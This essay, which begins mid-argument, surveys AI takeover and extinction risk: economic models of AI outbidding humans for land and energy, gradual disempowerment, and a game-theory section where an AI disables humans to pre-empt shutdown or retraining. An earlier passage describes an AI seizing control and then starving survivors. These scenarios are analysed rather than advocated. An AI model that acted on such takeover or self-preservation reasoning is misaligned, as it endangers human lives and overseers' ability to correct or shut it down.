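These findings support a weaker claim than the team's hypothesis. Extinction would be very hard to cause and wouldn't happen by accident, but the team couldn't rule out extinction from diseases or greenhouse gases. Vermeer also thinks someone could plausibly build an AI that met all four requirements, perhaps unintentionally. He still opposes stopping AI development because he thinks its benefits are too important to give up over such an uncertain danger.

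Critics of the study reply that an AI wouldn't need to kill everyone to win. In May 1940, German bombers destroyed the centre of Rotterdam and killed roughly a thousand people, in a country of about 9 million. The Dutch army surrendered within a day. An AI that took control in a similar way could then take as long as it liked to eliminate the survivors, using simple methods such as withholding food. Remote communities that could wait out an epidemic would find it harder to outlast an enemy that keeps looking for them.

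This reply shows that an AI could win control without the means to kill everyone. It could cause extinction afterwards, but it would still need a reason to do so. Some critics add that an AI much cleverer than people would find methods RAND never considered. That may be true, but nobody can test it, so it's a reason to distrust low estimates of the risk rather than evidence for a high one.

### Outbidding humans for land and energy

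An AI might have a reason to remove people if they were using land or energy that it wanted. But it could also get these things without violence, by paying more for them than people can.

The economist Anton Korinek modelled this kind of competition in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus* (2018). Economists usually treat machines as objects, but Korinek treats both humans and machines as agents that work, consume resources to maintain themselves, and multiply when they have more than they need. "Humans consume food and machines absorb electricity," he explains in Darden School of Business' *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, but he sees the same economic function in both. He applies to both Thomas Malthus's 1798 argument that a population tends to grow until its members have only just enough to live on.

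In his simplest version, the economy's output is

Y = T^α × (A(h)L(h) + A(m)L(m))^(1 − α)

T is the fixed supply of land, L(h) and L(m) are the numbers of humans and machines, and A(h) and A(m) are how much work each human and each machine does. α is the share of income that goes to landowners. Suppose α is 25 per cent, and a machine does four times as much work as a person but costs the same to keep going. The table shows where the human population would settle with these invented numbers, compared with a population of 1 in an economy without machines.

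| Share of the land that humans own | Human population | A worker's wage as a share of the cost of living |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9.0 | 25% |
| 50% | 6.9 | 21% |
| 10% | 1.8 | 19% |
| 5% | 0.95 | 19% |
| 0% | 0 | 19% |

In the table, nobody can live on wages alone. People survive on rent from land they own, because machines make land far more productive. If humans owned 5 per cent of the land, there would be almost as many of them as before the machines came. If they owned none, they would die out without anyone attacking them, even though that row has the highest output in the table.

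The calculation assumes that each side's share of the land stays fixed, but in a free market it wouldn't. Korinek suggests in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (2018) that AI agents might gradually accumulate resources because they are more productive and more patient than people. A family that needed money might sell its field to an AI company, and its children would then have no rent to live on.

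Korinek's general result is harsher. If machines keep getting more productive, human wages and numbers fall towards zero unless at least one of three conditions holds:

- Humans own everything, including the machines.
- AI has no use for the scarce resources that go into what people consume.
- AI can't get something essential to it without human work.

His slides give this result without a proof. The second condition resembles how species avoid competitive exclusion by living on different resources. The third holds today but would fail if AI systems could maintain themselves.

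Korinek calls it a fallacy to object that an economy needs human customers. A mine could sell metal to a chip factory, which could sell chips to a data centre, which could sell designs for better machines to the mine. All three could make a profit without selling anything to a person.

His Malthusian assumption is easier to challenge. Families in rich countries have few children even though they could feed more, so people wouldn't multiply ninefold just because they could afford to. But because people can choose how many children to have, a population can also shrink without anyone starving. If AI made housing very expensive, many couples might decide not to have children.

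Korinek proposes ways to keep people from being priced out. Governments could guarantee everyone enough income to live on, steer technology in a less harmful direction, or create a "human reservation" by giving people property that they can use but can't sell to AI.

### What happened to horses

Horses are the usual example of workers that machines replaced. In the nineteenth century, railways increased the demand for horses in America, because horses hauled goods to and from the stations. Lorries and tractors later took over that work. The number of American horses and mules fell from about 26 million around 1920 to roughly 3 million in 1960.

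*Superintelligence 17*, a summary of part of a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, describes the same two stages for people. Machines have long raised wages by making human work more valuable, but they may eventually replace that work. Wages would then fall to about the price of using a machine, which could be less than a person needs to live on. Rising wages would be poor evidence that people are safe, just as the number of horses in 1900 would have given an observer no reason to worry about them.

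Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, describe a way people could avoid this fate. In their model, automation lowers wages while capital accumulation raises them. Wages may rise forever if enough human tasks always remain too complex for machines. Horses soon ran out of tasks because they could do only a few kinds of work. Humans can do many more, but nobody knows whether the supply of tasks AI can't do is unlimited.

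Horses also had no property, and their owners decided how many to breed and when to send them to slaughter. People can own shares in the machines that replace them, and can vote to tax the machines they don't own. And horses didn't go extinct. Several million live in America today, mostly because people enjoy riding them.

### When the wage is 5 dollars and food costs 8

Even if AI became better than people at everything, it might still hire them. Suppose that in an hour an AI can write 100 reports or cook 20 meals, while a person can write one report or cook two meals. The AI gives up five reports for every meal it cooks, but the person gives up only half a report. If the AI trades the person two reports for each meal, it saves three reports per meal, and the person gets four reports for an hour's cooking instead of writing one. Economists call this comparative advantage. *AI Rights for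 Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) uses it to argue that humans may have something to sell for longer than many people expect.

The argument is correct, but it doesn't show that wages will be high enough to live on. Suppose a person earns 5 dollars a day working for AI companies, and food and shelter cost 3. The companies then start buying the land used for food and housing to build solar panels and data centres, which raises the cost of food and shelter to 8 dollars. The person is still better off trading than not, since 5 dollars is more than nothing, but 5 dollars is no longer enough to survive on.

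The advantage could also shrink. If building another AI costs less than feeding a cook, companies will build one to cook the meals, and the AI that writes reports won't have to stop writing to cook.

Korinek (2019), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents*, gives a rule for populations at the edge of subsistence. If income covers only part of the cost of living, the population shrinks to that fraction of its size each period, apart from its normal growth. If income is 5 dollars and the cost of living is 8 dollars, the fraction is 62.5 per cent. With 25-year periods and no other growth, 8 billion people would become about 73 million after ten periods. In an ordinary famine, the decline eventually stops because the survivors have more land each. Here, AI companies would take over the land that people left.

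A small amount of help would prevent this. Giving everyone the missing 3 dollars a day would cost about 8.8 trillion dollars a year, less than a tenth of what the world now produces. An economy full of capable AI could easily afford it. People would survive if they owned enough to support themselves or still had the power to demand the money.

### Losing the power to demand it

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose this power without any AI trying to take it. Governments and markets serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy. But Kulveit and colleagues think a less visible reason matters more: governments and markets need people to function. A state that depends on its citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials has to keep many of them healthy, educated and willing to cooperate.

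In the United States, workers receive about 60 per cent of national income, and consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent of the economy. If AI did most of the work, people would have less to spend, and companies would have less reason to make what people need. Governments could tax AI profits instead of wages. They could use AI for policing and no longer need officers who might refuse to fire on a crowd. Wages might rise at first and then collapse before machines could do every job, which would leave people little time to respond.

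Ideas also depend on people to survive. A religion that told its followers to starve would soon die out. But if AI systems wrote and passed on most of what people read, a harmful idea could outlive the people it harmed. Kulveit and colleagues see a minor early example in "Sydney", an unstable and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and even other companies' models could then easily reproduce the same personality.

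The state could respond by taxing AI companies and giving everyone an income, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that this would make people more dependent on the state just as the state needs them less. They compare this to governments funded by oil, which often give little attention to their citizens because they don't need their taxes.

Norway is a counterexample, because it discovered a major oil field in 1969 and has remained a democracy. This suggests that strong institutions can survive a change in where the money comes from, especially if they are in place first. Norway is only a partial test, because it still needs its people to run its offices and serve in its army.

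Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but control a shrinking share of the economy, which fits the definition of displacement even if nobody dies from it. Absolute disempowerment means people can't reliably get food or shelter. It could end in extinction, mainly because AI systems would outbid people for land and energy. Losing influence endangers human survival mostly because people could no longer prevent this.

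### Would competition punish kindness?

A state run by AI might still choose to look after its people. Scientific American's *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future* (November 2023) explains why that might not last. It describes two such states, neither of which needs human labor. The first devotes itself to its people's pleasure, while the second spends less on them and more on resources and technology. The second grows more powerful, might conquer the first, and might eventually get rid of its own people.

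If the second state's economy grew by 4 per cent a year and the first's by 3 per cent, the second would be about 2.6 times as large after a century. But a larger state doesn't always conquer a smaller one. Luxembourg is independent today beside neighbours with far larger economies, although Germany invaded it in both world wars. Alliances and treaties can protect a generous state, but the article's argument would apply again if they failed.

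Existing societies also support many people whose work they don't need. More than a fifth of the European Union's population is over 65, and most of these people live on pensions, savings and property. They are safe because the law protects what they own and they can vote. If all humans retired, the same arrangements might protect them.

Kulveit and colleagues would answer that pensioners live among people who are still needed. Workers pay for pensions partly because they have elderly parents and expect to grow old themselves. AI systems would have neither reason to support humans. Property offers independent protection only to those who have it, and the *World Inequality Report* estimated in 2021 that the poorer half of humanity owned about 2 per cent of all wealth. If a few rich families owned the AI companies, their survival could prevent human extinction while billions of others had too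 little to live on.

Political resistance might work earlier, while governments still need people. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual disempowerment, points out that such accounts assume technology keeps advancing without interruption. People who are losing their incomes may interrupt it by striking, rioting or electing governments that restrict AI. Whether that is enough would depend on how early they act and whether other countries do the same. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that profit from AI to use their money to influence voters and politicians, and they say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

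### Why we don't trade with ants

Katja Grace (2023) thinks people don't trade with ants because they can't explain a job to the ants or promise to pay them. She thinks people who worry about AI miss this reason when they say, as they often do, that AI would no more trade with humans than humans trade with ants. Ants could do useful work, such as cleaning the insides of pipes. She estimates that a million ants could keep the floor of a small cafeteria clean for about 5 dollars' worth of food a day.

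AI systems can talk to people, so they wouldn't face the communication barrier that exists between people and ants. But ants can do things that people can't, while humans may eventually have no skill that AI lacks. Grace accepts this but doesn't expect people to become useless as soon as AI becomes powerful. Even people with no skills can agree to move out of the way, which may be easier for an AI than fighting them.

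That last kind of bargain offers little comfort. If people could tell ants to leave the kitchen or die, the ants would be better off leaving than being poisoned, but they would still lose the kitchen. Humans could likewise accept many such offers, each better than the alternative, and end up with very little land.

Humans might keep some land if AI had little use for it. Scientific American points out that bacteria still thrive more than 500 million years after large animals appeared, partly because new forms of life created new ways of living without eliminating all the old ones. Machines don't need oxygen or food, so they might mine the outer planets and leave Earth to humans. But an AI would probably use the nearest land and sunlight first unless something stopped it.

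Humans might also survive if AI liked having them around. *Malthusian Competition (not as bad as it seems)* uses pets to show that supply and demand can create a niche as well as destroy one. Dogs are numerous because people want them. But owners decide where their dogs live and whether they breed, so humans kept this way would survive without having influence.

### Giving AI something to lose

Salib and Goldstein want to make peace worth more to AI systems than war. They model a conflict between humans and a capable AI with different goals. Humans attack by shutting down, retraining or taking complete control of the AI, while the AI attacks by permanently disabling humans.

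| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI gets 5,000, humans get 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | AI gets 0, humans get 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Humans and the AI would do best overall by leaving each other alone. But each side gains by attacking whatever the other does, so both attack and end up with a payoff of 1,000. Threatening the AI with punishment doesn't help, because it already expects humans to shut it down.

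A right not to be deleted might help, but only for some payoffs. Humans who controlled a peaceful AI would have to leave it a payoff of more than 1,000, or it would do better by fighting. They would also have to keep more than 3,000 for themselves, or they would do better by leaving it alone. Humans can meet both conditions if total control is worth 5,000, but not if it's worth 3,999. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that an AI would believe a promise that humans could break whenever it suited them.

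They therefore propose letting AI systems own property, make contracts and sue, as companies can. An AI might, for example, sell a cancer treatment in return for computing time. No court could enforce a general peace treaty between humans and AIs, because after a successful attack nobody would be left to bring a case. But many small deals could make peace more profitable for both sides.

Suppose trade adds 500 a year to each side's 3,000. Attacking a peaceful partner gains 2,000 at once, so peace is worth more if trade lasts longer than four years. If the AI expects human work to be worthless in three years, it still gains by attacking. Even with trade, a side that expects to be attacked does better by attacking too, because it gets 1,000 instead of nothing. Trade can make peace stable between parties that already expect peace, but it may not lead them to expect it.

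Their proposal also conflicts with Korinek's first condition for human survival, that AI own no property. An AI with property has more to lose from a war, but it can also buy the land people live on. One compromise would be to let AI systems own computers and money but not farmland or water, as in Korinek's human reservation. AI systems would then have an incentive to get the restriction lifted, and people would have to keep enough influence over the law to refuse.
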